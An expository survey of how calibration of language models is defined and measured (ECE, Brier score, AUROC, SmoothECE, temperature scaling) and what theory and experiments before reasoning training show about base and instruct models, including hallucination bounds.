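# Calibration of Large Language Models Before Reasoning Training

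## How calibration is defined and measured

Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to predictions matches how often they come true. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) uses the standard example of a weather forecast, which is perfectly calibrated if it rains on exactly 10% of the days given a 10% chance of rain. The same test applies to a large language model, which assigns a probability to each piece of text it produces. If the model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers in which it has 70% confidence should be right.

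Researchers had been running this test on language models for some years before 2024, when OpenAI introduced o1, the first in a line of reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The older results still matter because anyone who claims that reasoning training improves or damages calibration needs a baseline for comparison, usually a model without that training.

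### From a prompt to a sampled answer

A language model first cuts its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For the next position it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default. In a vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the top token has probability 0.67 at T = 1. Raising T to 2 flattens the probabilities and lowers the top token's to 0.51, while reducing T to 0.5 sharpens them and raises it to 0.87. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a token that marks the end. As T approaches zero, the software almost always draws the most probable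 token.

Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that a higher temperature increases the spread of a single choice among fixed options. They dispute the common view that it also makes whole texts more varied, because each token in a text changes the probabilities of the next.

The sequence likelihood of an answer is the product of its token probabilities. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a sequence likelihood of 0.36. This is the probability of one exact wording, and "Paris" and "It is Paris" have separate likelihoods, so the figure need not equal the probability that the answer is correct. Mattei and Loureiro therefore distinguish two meanings of calibration for language models. Next-token calibration means that token probabilities match how often those tokens follow in text. Semantic calibration means that confidence in an answer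 to a question matches how often such answers are right. Almost all question-answering experiments study semantic calibration, even when they derive confidence from token probabilities.

### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes a very large body of text, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) classes this stage as distribution estimation, in which the target is the correct probability for every possible continuation. The result is a base model, which continues text without any particular tendency to answer questions. For example, Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a base model may well follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy. Experimenters therefore put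 questions to base models in a fixed format, often after a few solved examples.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model on examples of instructions and good responses. Lambert notes that the loss function is the same as in pre-training, except that only the response tokens count towards it. But *Express Your Doubts* points out that developers pick the responses for helpfulness, so the responses need not have the same distribution as ordinary text.

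Learning from human preferences is a larger change. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses with high predicted reward. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the early pattern, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons in one stage. The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which shares its title with Lambert's book, describes DPO as the best-known method without an explicit reward model. Rewards can affect calibration because, as *Express Your Doubts* observes, a reward applies to a single output and not to a distribution, so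 a model could maximise it by putting all its probability on the one best response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which partly limits this effect. A model that has been through SFT, and usually preference training as well, is called an instruct model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) named, replaces the reward model with a check, such as whether the final number in a maths problem is correct. At large scale, this stage produces reasoning models, and it marks the limit of the older literature. That limit is slightly blurred because Tülu 3 is itself an instruct model with a short RLVR run at the end, on roughly 10,000 prompts, whereas DeepSeek R1 went through large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Developers can also fine-tune a model on another model's written reasoning. *Thinking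 Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) counts these models as reasoning models too, but in a separate class from those that went through reinforcement learning themselves.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, state the definition that most later work uses. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

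Calibration cannot be checked directly at every confidence value, because confidence can take any value and a finite test contains few answers, perhaps only one, at any exact value. Researchers usually sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration lies on the diagonal, and bars below it indicate overconfidence. Błasiok and Nakkiran trace the practice to reliability tables that meteorologists were making by 1920. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues mention, so a large gap may come from only a handful of answers.

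Guo and colleagues drew such diagrams for image classifiers and found that newer networks were more accurate but less well calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, confidence differed from accuracy by an average of about 5 percentage points for a five-layer network designed in 1998 and about 17 for a modern 110-layer network. The modern network's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

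Measuring a language model's calibration requires deciding which of its answers are correct. This is trivial for multiple-choice questions. For free-text answers, researchers use human graders, word overlap with a reference answer, or another language model as judge. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that the choice of method profoundly affects an experiment's conclusions.

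### Expected calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × | acc(b) − conf(b) |

Here n is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc(b) is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf(b) is their mean confidence. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its answers fall into two bins. The first bin has 60 answers with a mean confidence of 0.9, and 45 are correct, so accuracy is 0.75 and the gap is 0.15. The second has 40 answers with a mean confidence of 0.6, and 24 are correct, so accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is zero. ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

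AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination instead. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an expected AUROC of 0.5. The example has 69 correct and 31 incorrect answers, which form 2,139 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. If every answer has its group's mean confidence, the correct answer has higher confidence in 720 pairs and ties in 1,059, so the AUROC is 0.58.

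The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and an incorrect one as 0. Lower scores are better. A constant confidence of 0.5 always scores 0.25, and the Brier score in the example is 0.222. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early study from the AI company Anthropic, uses the Brier score because it reflects both calibration and discrimination.

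Changing the scores while leaving the answers alone shows how differently the three measures behave:

| Confidence in the group of 60 / the group of 40 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 / 0.60 (the original) | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.45 / 0.30 (every score halved) | 0.30 | 0.299 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 / 0.60 (each group's true accuracy) | 0 | 0.209 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 / 0.69 (overall accuracy for every answer) | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |

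Halving the scores more than triples ECE, and correcting them brings it to zero. AUROC stays the same in both cases because it depends only on the order of the scores, which neither rescaling changes. The last row shows a weakness of ECE, since a model that assigns 69% to every answer is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in deciding which answers to check. The Brier score does rate that model worse than the corrected scores, but only by a small margin.

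Real models can also be poorly calibrated yet good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, so the two abilities need separate measurements. Zeng and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an instruct model, to state its confidence along with its answers. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, it got 23% right, with a very poor ECE of 0.57 and a quite good AUROC of 0.80. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA-Diamond, its ECE was better, at 0.35, but its AUROC was worse, at 0.72.

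### Temperature scaling

When a model's confidence scores rank well but are poorly calibrated, one can try to correct only their scale. Guo and colleagues compared several ways of doing this and found that the simplest, temperature scaling, usually worked best. It divides all of a trained network's logits by a single number T, chosen to maximize the likelihood of the correct labels in a held-out validation set. A T above 1 lowers the confidence of an overconfident network. Accuracy is unchanged because the most probable option stays the same. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, a far more flexible method with thousands of parameters, overfitted the validation set and raised ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling helped less on text. It reduced ECE from 8.0% to 4.1% for a classifier of newsgroup posts and gave no improvement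 for a classifier of Reuters news articles whose ECE was already under 1%.

Guo and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no earlier use of temperature for calibration. Mattei and Loureiro have since found that the statistician David Cox used the same one-parameter adjustment in 1958 to test whether probabilities for binary events were calibrated. The 2017 paper introduced the method to modern networks and made it popular.

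Guo and colleagues attribute the miscalibration to overfitting, which would explain why the repair works even though it uses the same loss the network was trained on. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, test error continued to fall from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse. The repair adjusts only one parameter, so it can undo much of that damage without overfitting again. Mattei and Loureiro consider the explanation more complicated, because theoretical work on simpler models finds that calibration does not steadily worsen as the number of parameters increases.

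Temperature scaling has two limitations when applied to language models. First, it assumes that the validation questions resemble the test questions, so a temperature fitted on trivia may not suit arithmetic. Second, it preserves the order of options within a question, but not necessarily the order of confidences across questions. For example, one question might have option probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first has the higher top probability, but at T = 0.5 the top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.57, so the second is now higher. With more than two options, temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC somewhat, unlike the rescaling in the table above.

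### Why the bins matter

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) notes that ECE is by far the most common calibration measure and examines its best-known defect, which is that tiny changes in the predictions can make it jump. If a model gives 100 answers, all with confidence 0.5, and 50 are right, ECE is zero. If the confidence of the right answers then rises to 0.501 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.499, ECE with ten equal-width bins jumps to 0.499, because the bin boundary at 0.5 separates the two groups. With fifteen equal-width bins, both groups fall in the same bin and ECE is still zero.

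The example is contrived, but papers do use different binning conventions. Guo and colleagues use 15 bins of equal width. Kadavath and colleagues use 10 bins with equal numbers of predictions. Zeng and colleagues report both kinds, which helps show how much the choice matters. For DeepSeek-V3 on the AIME the two figures are 0.570 and 0.572, a difference too small to change any conclusion. For Skywork-OR1-32B, a reasoning model, on a set of reasoning puzzles they are 0.074 and 0.053. The choice of bins seems to matter most where the error is small, which is also where people claim that a model is well calibrated or rank two good models against each other. In *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) show that such a ranking can reverse. Among versions of one image classifier, the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed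 when they went from 2,000 bins to 5. They also show that binned ECE can be lower for a predictor that always reports one half than for one that reports the true probability of every event, because the constant predictor puts all its cases in one bin and so has less sampling noise.

SmoothECE, from Błasiok and Nakkiran, measures calibration error without bins. At each point on the confidence scale, it averages the difference between outcome and confidence over all answers, giving nearby answers more weight under a bell-shaped curve. It then averages the size of those differences along the scale. The method sets the curve's width equal to the resulting error, so two researchers with the same data get the same figure. In the contrived example, SmoothECE is near 0.02, regardless of how the bins for ECE are drawn. On one data set that Błasiok and Nakkiran plot, ECE with 15 bins is 0.161 and SmoothECE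 is 0.138 ± 0.016, so the two can give similar results on ordinary data. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists a different metric that is also called "smooth ECE", which smooths the outcomes themselves with a fixed width of 0.01.

### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures require a confidence value, which researchers can get from a language model in three ways. They can use token probabilities, such as the likelihood of the whole answer, the probability of an option's letter, or P(True), which is the probability of the token "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is correct. They can also ask the same question many times and calculate either the share of answers that match or the answers' spread over distinct meanings, which is called semantic entropy. Finally, they can use stated confidence, which is a number or phrase,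 such as "80%", that the model writes in its reply.

Some of the numbers that researchers extract in these ways are not confidences in the sense that calibration requires. Perplexity, which is computed from the average log-probability of the tokens, starts at 1 and has no upper limit. Entropy is not a probability either. Both are uncertainty scores, which means only that a higher value should indicate a more likely error. AUROC can be computed from such scores directly, but ECE has no meaning for them until they are converted to confidences. Liu and colleagues report that researchers sometimes use "uncertainty" and "confidence" interchangeably, and that many studies evaluate by AUROC. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) also treats ranking and calibration as separate objectives. It finds that methods based on agreement among samples, or on a single pass through the model, are often well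 suited to ranking because their signals are relative. A high AUROC in such a paper is evidence of discrimination but does not show whether the scores are calibrated.

Liu and colleagues also distinguish uncertainty about a question from confidence in one answer to it. If a model puts 95% of its probability on one answer and 5% on another, its uncertainty about the question is low. But one sample in twenty will be the second answer, in which its confidence is also low. Scoring questions and scoring answers can therefore give different results for the same output.

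Researchers can convert an uncertainty score into a confidence if they have a set of answers already marked right or wrong. They fit a curve from score to observed accuracy, for example by isotonic regression, which assumes only that accuracy never rises as uncertainty rises. The resulting ECE measures the calibration of the score and the curve together, on questions like those in the marked set, and is only weak evidence of how well calibrated the model was before the fitting.

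## What theory predicts for models trained on next tokens

A base model may be well calibrated before anyone fits a curve to its scores, because pre-training minimises log loss, also known as cross-entropy. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.61 if it was 0.01.

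### How log loss favours calibrated probabilities

Suppose a model chooses between two answers. On some group of questions it gives its preferred answer probability q, and that answer is right in a share a of them. Its average log loss is

L(q) = −a ln q − (1 − a) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is (q − a) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below a and positive when q is above it, so the loss is lowest at q = a. A model that is 70% confident and 60% right has a loss of about 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% cuts the loss to 0.673. A model that always assigned 50% confidence would have a loss of 0.693, slightly better than the overconfident model, even though the overconfident model is right more often than not.

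Statisticians call a loss proper if predicting the true probabilities minimises its expected value. The cross-entropy loss used in next-token training is proper, and so is the Brier score. Accuracy gives a model no incentive to predict the true probabilities, since lowering the probability of its top answer from 0.7 to 0.6 doesn't change which answer it gives.

The log loss of a text is the sum of the losses of its tokens, so the argument applies at every position. A model with the lowest possible loss would reproduce the true distribution of text and would be calibrated in every sense, but no real model reaches that loss. A more realistic hope is that training removes any miscalibration that a simple change to the model would fix. Even calibrated token probabilities don't guarantee good text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives the example of trigram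 models, which predict each word from the two before it. These models are naturally calibrated at the level of tokens but mostly generate gibberish.

### From token probabilities to meanings

The harder question is why a model that trains on tokens should be calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer the most developed explanation. They start with a collapsing function B, which maps every possible answer to a question onto one of a finite set of classes. If B groups answers by meaning, every way of wording the answer "Paris" falls in one class. The probability of class k for question x is then the total probability of all the strings z in it:

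π_x(k) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all z with B(x, z) = k

The semantic confidence is the probability of the most probable class, and the model counts as correct if that class matches the reference answer. The model is calibrated with respect to B if its semantic confidence matches its accuracy. This definition applies only to the most common answer to each question, not to each sampled answer.

Nakkiran and colleagues then consider a family of changes to the model. For each question, a change multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. The value of τ lies between −1 and 1 and may depend only on the semantic confidence. In the example above, e^τ = 0.643 turns 0.7 into 0.45, which becomes 0.6 after rescaling against the remaining 0.3. A model is locally loss-optimal for this family if no change in it lowers the model's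 average log loss.

Their main theorem is that a model is perfectly calibrated with respect to B if and only if it is locally loss-optimal for this family. At τ = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to τ equals confidence minus accuracy, which is 0.1 in the example. If there is a gap at any confidence level, a small τ of the right sign therefore lowers the loss. When there is no gap anywhere, the slope is zero, and because the loss is convex in τ, no change of this kind can lower the loss.

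The theorem holds for any model, any set of questions and any collapsing function. But it only shows that two properties occur together, so we still need a reason to think that actual models have either.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues fill this gap with two further steps, and they are open about having only partial proofs of them.

One step is an assumption, taken from earlier work by Błasiok and others, that pre-training leaves a model close to locally loss-optimal for any change the model could easily learn. The reasoning is that training would already have made any easy change that lowered the loss. The supporting theorem is roughly that if small networks can represent a set of changes, the best network in a somewhat larger class has little to gain from them. Actual training may not find the best network in its class, so the theorem makes the assumption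 plausible but doesn't establish it.

The other step concerns which changes are easy. The changes in the theorem act on whole answers, but the model produces one token at a time, so it has to start adjusting at the first token. Suppose its answers to a question begin with "Paris" 30% of the time, "The" 60% and "Rome" 10%, and two thirds of the answers beginning with "The" go on to name Paris. Paris then has a probability of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. To lower this to 0.6 by the method above, the model must begin with "Paris" 26% of the time, "The" 61% and "Rome" 13%, and then name Paris in 56% of the answers that begin with "The". The factor for each token is 1 − g + g·e^τ, where g is the chance that an answer will be in the top class once the model has written that token. The model therefore needs some estimate of g to apply the factor.

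Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can compute the adjusted token probabilities from the original ones and these values of g. A model could therefore represent this circuit, but training might still fail to find it.

Together, the steps predict that a base model will be calibrated about meanings if it can predict, before writing anything, how often its answers will have each meaning. The model doesn't have to know which answer is right, so an experimenter can check this condition without an answer key. This makes the theory easier to test than most.

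The theory predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer directly. Models may not be calibrated after preference training or reinforcement learning, because these methods, unlike supervised fine-tuning, do not minimise log loss. Chain of thought can break calibration even in a base model, because on a hard problem the model usually cannot predict its final answer until it has written out the steps. The theory covers only the probability of the top answer. Calibration of the whole distribution over answers would require a far larger family of changes, which Nakkiran and colleagues do not expect a model to learn.

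### The experiments

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruct models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets with open-ended answers: GSM8K (grade-school maths), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA, whose factual questions were written to be hard for OpenAI's models of the time. Each prompt had five solved examples, written in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for the maths datasets only, a chain of thought.

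For each question they drew 50 answers at temperature 1. They used simple text matching to extract the final answer from short answers and from chains of thought in maths. For the rest, they used another model, Qwen3-14B, to reduce each answer to its core and, on the two factual datasets, to judge which answers meant the same. They took the share of the most common answer as the confidence and measured calibration with SmoothECE, with the smoothing width fixed at 0.05 rather than set automatically.

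Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Models with under a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as the largest, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Answering in a sentence rather than a phrase made little difference, as the theory predicts, because a full sentence adds variety in wording but not in meaning.

Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. The clearest evidence on the cause comes from comparing the base model Mistral-7B with two models fine-tuned from it, one with supervised fine-tuning alone and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was much worse calibrated than the other two. This fits the idea that the loss matters more than whether a model has been fine-tuned, although the comparison covers only one base model and DPO also uses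 different data from supervised fine-tuning.

The sampling method can make even a perfectly calibrated model look slightly overconfident on close calls. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the one that comes up more often will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average. This bias would make the finding for base models harder to observe, so it can't be the explanation for that finding.

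Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They added a LoRA adapter, a small set of trainable weights, to each of five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it on GSM8K to output the original model's final answers straight from the question. For the chain-of-thought style, the adapter had to predict the answer the original model would reach by reasoning, without generating the reasoning itself. They then compared the distance between the adapter's and the original model's distributions with the original model's calibration error. Across the 15 combinations of model and style, the two were positively correlated.

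The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. All the points with both a large mismatch and a large calibration error were chain-of-thought runs, except for the smallest model answering in sentences. Any difference between chain of thought and direct answers could explain much of the pattern. The small model is the most informative case because it had both problems without using a chain of thought. More such cases on datasets other than GSM8K would make the mechanism considerably more convincing.

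The theory is also consistent with the poor calibration of image classifiers, which Guo and colleagues attributed to overfitting. Unlike developers of many classifiers, developers of language models stop training before the test loss rises, so Nakkiran and colleagues expect the finished model to be close to locally loss-optimal.

### Why chain of thought made base models underconfident

On both maths datasets, base models that were calibrated when they answered immediately became more accurate but underconfident with a chain of thought. This happens because the most common answer is the one scored. Suppose that, on every question, each chain of thought has a 70% chance of reaching the right number, and the wrong answers are scattered. The most common answer among 50 chains is then right more than 99% of the time, but only about 70% of the chains give it, so confidence is about 0.7 while accuracy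 is close to 1.

A model is calibrated at 0.7 only if its most common answer is wrong on 30% of the questions where that answer has probability 0.7. This happens when most samples repeat the same factual error, as is plausible with trivia. On GSM8K, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a small lead over the alternatives. Raising the probability of that answer would lower the log loss, but the model would need to predict, from the first token of its reasoning, which chains lead to it.

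Instruct models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2. The theory allows either result, so it does not predict whether combining reasoning with reinforcement learning will make a model underconfident or overconfident.

### Drift in long texts

Local loss optimality is an assumption about what training achieves, and older work on long texts gives some reason for doubt. Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, compared a model's uncertainty about the next word in real text with its uncertainty in text it had generated itself. They measured this by the entropy rate, which is the average entropy per word. Its exponential is roughly the number of plausible choices for the next word. In a model that matched real text, this number would stay the same however long the model went on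 writing. In all four models they tested, it was much higher by the 700th generated word:

| Model | Training text | Choices per word in real text | Choices per word in its own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | Penn Treebank | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | Google Billion Words | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | Google Billion Words | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | WebText | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The first two are recurrent networks, an older design, and the other two are transformers, the design behind most later language models. GPT-2's figure of 23.7 comes from a handful of New York Times articles, because OpenAI had not published the model's training or validation text.

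A low average loss cannot rule out such drift. If a model's loss is within ε per word of the best possible, over texts of T words with a vocabulary of M, then Braverman and colleagues bound the gap between its loss on real text and the entropy rate of its own text by

√(2ε(T + 1)) × (ln M + ln(1/ε) / T)

The bound strictly applies to the model with a tiny share of uniform random text mixed in, which prevents infinite losses. With ε = 0.001, T = 700 and M = 50,000, the bound is 12.8, which is uninformative because the largest possible entropy is ln 50,000 = 10.8.

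They also show that the worst case can occur. A model could be perfect except that at each word it has a 1 in 700 chance of switching permanently to random words. On real text, this fault raises the loss by at most about 0.0014 nats per word, which is hardly noticeable. Yet 63% of the texts the model generates will have switched to random words by the 700th word.

The proposed repair uses the same principle as the theorem of Nakkiran and colleagues. It raises the probability of each whole text to some power, rescales the results to sum to one, and chooses the power that minimises log loss. At the minimum, the entropy of the adjusted model's text equals its loss on real text. Rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which is infeasible in practice, so Braverman and colleagues also give an approximation that adjusts the probability of each word according to how uncertain the model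 would be about the next one. For a recurrent network, this reduced the number of choices per word in long generated texts by almost 20.

This seems to count against the view that training leaves no easy improvement unused, since one extra parameter was enough to improve the models. A defender can reply that the correction is not so easy, because the model must look one step ahead for every candidate word. The four models also use designs from 2016 to 2019, so we can't infer the size of the drift in current models from theirs. An answer of a few words also leaves little room for drift, much less than a long chain of thought does.

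### Why a calibrated base model still produces false statements

Kalai and Vempala prove that a well-calibrated language model will make some false statements about arbitrary facts, which are facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They define a hallucination as a plausible but false statement of this type.

Their notion of calibration compares the probability that a model generates a statement with how often the statement occurs in real text. Unlike the notion used so far, it involves no questions or answers. A model is calibrated in this sense if, for every z, the statements it generates with probability z have an average frequency of z in real text.

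The argument begins with the facts that are missing from the training data. A classical result from Good and Turing estimates how much of future text will state such facts: it is about the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20%, a calibrated model must devote about 20% of its output to statements it has never seen. Nothing in the data separates the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of that output is false. With 99% probability over the possible training sets,

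hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

where n is the number of training documents. With a share of 20%, miscalibration of 0.02, one fact for every 100,000 falsehoods and a million documents, the model must hallucinate in at least 17% of its statements of this kind.

No general lower bound on the hallucination rate can be much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a trivial model that spreads the estimated 20% of probability evenly over all unseen statements and the other 80% evenly over the seen ones. This model is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates no more than 20% of the time, but it has no other use.

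The proof assumes that each document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that all the training data are true, that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that there is no prompt. Kalai and Vempala regard most of these assumptions as generous to the model, though they concede that having several facts in a document might reduce hallucination. The most important assumption is regularity, meaning that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency, but real facts overlap and follow partial patterns. Without the condition on frequencies, the error term grows with n. *Innovation* (2026) calculates that the bound then becomes vacuous once n exceeds |U|/K − 1, where |U| is the number of unseen statements and K limits the number of facts, which is a serious restriction for a large training corpus.

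The bound does not apply to facts that appear many times, or to arithmetic, which follows rules. Kalai and Vempala note that most published articles are mentioned more than once, so the fake citations that language models became notorious for probably have another cause, such as limited capacity.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the argument to prompts and to models that can answer "I don't know". They turn the language model into a classifier, which calls a response valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. They test the classifier on an equal mixture of real text and random errors. If |V| is the number of valid responses, then without prompts

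error rate of the model ≥ 2 × error rate of the classifier − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between the share of real text above the threshold and the share of the model's output above it. In the proof, each random error that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so together these errors make up at least as large a share of the model's output as of the list of errors. If the classifier rejects some share of real text, the share of the model's output below the threshold must be within δ of that. Valid text below the threshold can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

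Pre-training should make δ small because δ equals the size of the slope of the log loss when all the probabilities above the threshold are scaled up or down together, and that slope is zero at a minimum of the loss. A small δ is a much weaker requirement than a low ECE because δ is measured at only one threshold.

For arbitrary facts with prompts, the bound again depends on the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong dates each, a share of 20% gives a minimum error rate of about 18% minus δ with 100 million training examples. With one million, the minimum is only about 8% minus δ, because the statistical error term is still large.

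These results are compatible with good calibration in the sense of Nakkiran and colleagues. Suppose a base model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each date a probability of 1/365. Any date it gives is almost certainly wrong, but its confidence of 1/365 is correct. The error occurs because the model samples an answer despite its low confidence, which repeated sampling would reveal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of one of them, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts.

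The theorems do not make hallucination inevitable for every language model. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers from a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it does not match the distribution of ordinary text, so its δ is large. In this sense, losing calibration after pre-training can be an improvement. Both papers cite GPT-4, whose calibration on a multiple-choice test worsened after reinforcement learning, though that test measures a different kind of calibration from the one in the theorems.

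### Away from the training distribution

These arguments all assume that the questions come from the model's training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues can derive calibration on GSM8K only for a model trained on GSM8K alone. They suggest that pre-training data are so broad that a model behaves as if it had trained on each test set, and their results for base models on four datasets are consistent with this.

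Calibration on a mixture does not guarantee calibration on its parts. Suppose a model is 70% confident on two equally common kinds of question, and is right on 85% of one kind and 55% of the other. Over both kinds together it is perfectly calibrated, but on a test of only the second kind it is overconfident by 15 points. Nakkiran and colleagues show that calibration on each part corresponds to local loss optimality for a larger family of changes, which also depend on the kind of question. The model must therefore be able to tell the kinds apart. This is easy for school maths and trivia, but may be much harder for, for example, questions with and without a false premise.

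Frequency is likely to matter too. Correcting the overconfidence on the second kind of question would reduce log loss by about 0.05 per question. If such questions make up a millionth of the training text, the average reduction is tiny, and training puts little pressure on the model to make the correction. Specialist questions, where users might most want reliable confidence, are often rare in training text.

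Some tests depart from the training distribution on purpose. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions, and Nakkiran and colleagues say that miscalibration there would be consistent with their theory. Kalai and colleagues treat unfamiliar prompts as a separate cause of error, and give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. An unusual prompt format can have a similar effect on an otherwise ordinary question. None of the theorems gives the size or direction of the miscalibration in such cases, so both have to be measured experimentally.

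## Experiments with fixed answer options

The easiest experiments to interpret fix the possible answers in advance. The experimenter writes a question, labels the options with letters and ends the prompt with "Answer:". The next token should be one of the letters, and each letter's probability serves as the model's confidence in that option. A single pass through the model gives a confidence for every option, and marking the answers requires no judge.

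A model usually assigns some probability to tokens other than the option letters, such as the first word of an option. A common remedy is to rescale the letters' probabilities so that they sum to 1. If A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.42, 0.18, 0.06 and 0.04, the confidence in A is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.60. The same method works when the only options are True and False.

### Results from 2020

Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, studied BERT and RoBERTa, two models with 110 million parameters that learn to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned both as classifiers, which output a probability for each label and write no text. There were three tasks: deciding whether one sentence implies or contradicts another (SNLI), whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same (QQP), and which of four continuations of a sentence is most plausible (SWAG). For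 each task they also had a test set from a different source, on which the models did worse. RoBERTa's ECE, in percent, was:

| Test data | As trained | With temperature scaling | With label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 1.9 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| MNLI (different source) | 3.6 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| QQP | 2.3 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| TwitterPPDB (different source) | 9.6 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| SWAG | 1.8 | 0.8 | 8.8 |
| HellaSWAG (different source) | 11.9 | 11.2 | 2.1 |

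RoBERTa was well calibrated on familiar data before any correction. On HellaSWAG, its accuracy dropped from 82% to 42%, and its confidence did not fall enough to match. Fitting a temperature on SWAG hardly helped, because the best temperature was 1.1 for SWAG and 2.8 for HellaSWAG. Pre-training still seems to have helped calibration, since two smaller networks without it had calibration errors of 20% and 40% on HellaSWAG.

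Label smoothing trains the model to put 90% of its probability on the right label and spread the other 10% over the remaining labels. It gave very good calibration on HellaSWAG but made calibration worse on all three familiar datasets. Lowering confidence on all questions helps where a model is overconfident and hurts elsewhere, so the HellaSWAG result isn't evidence that the model got better at recognising unfamiliar questions.

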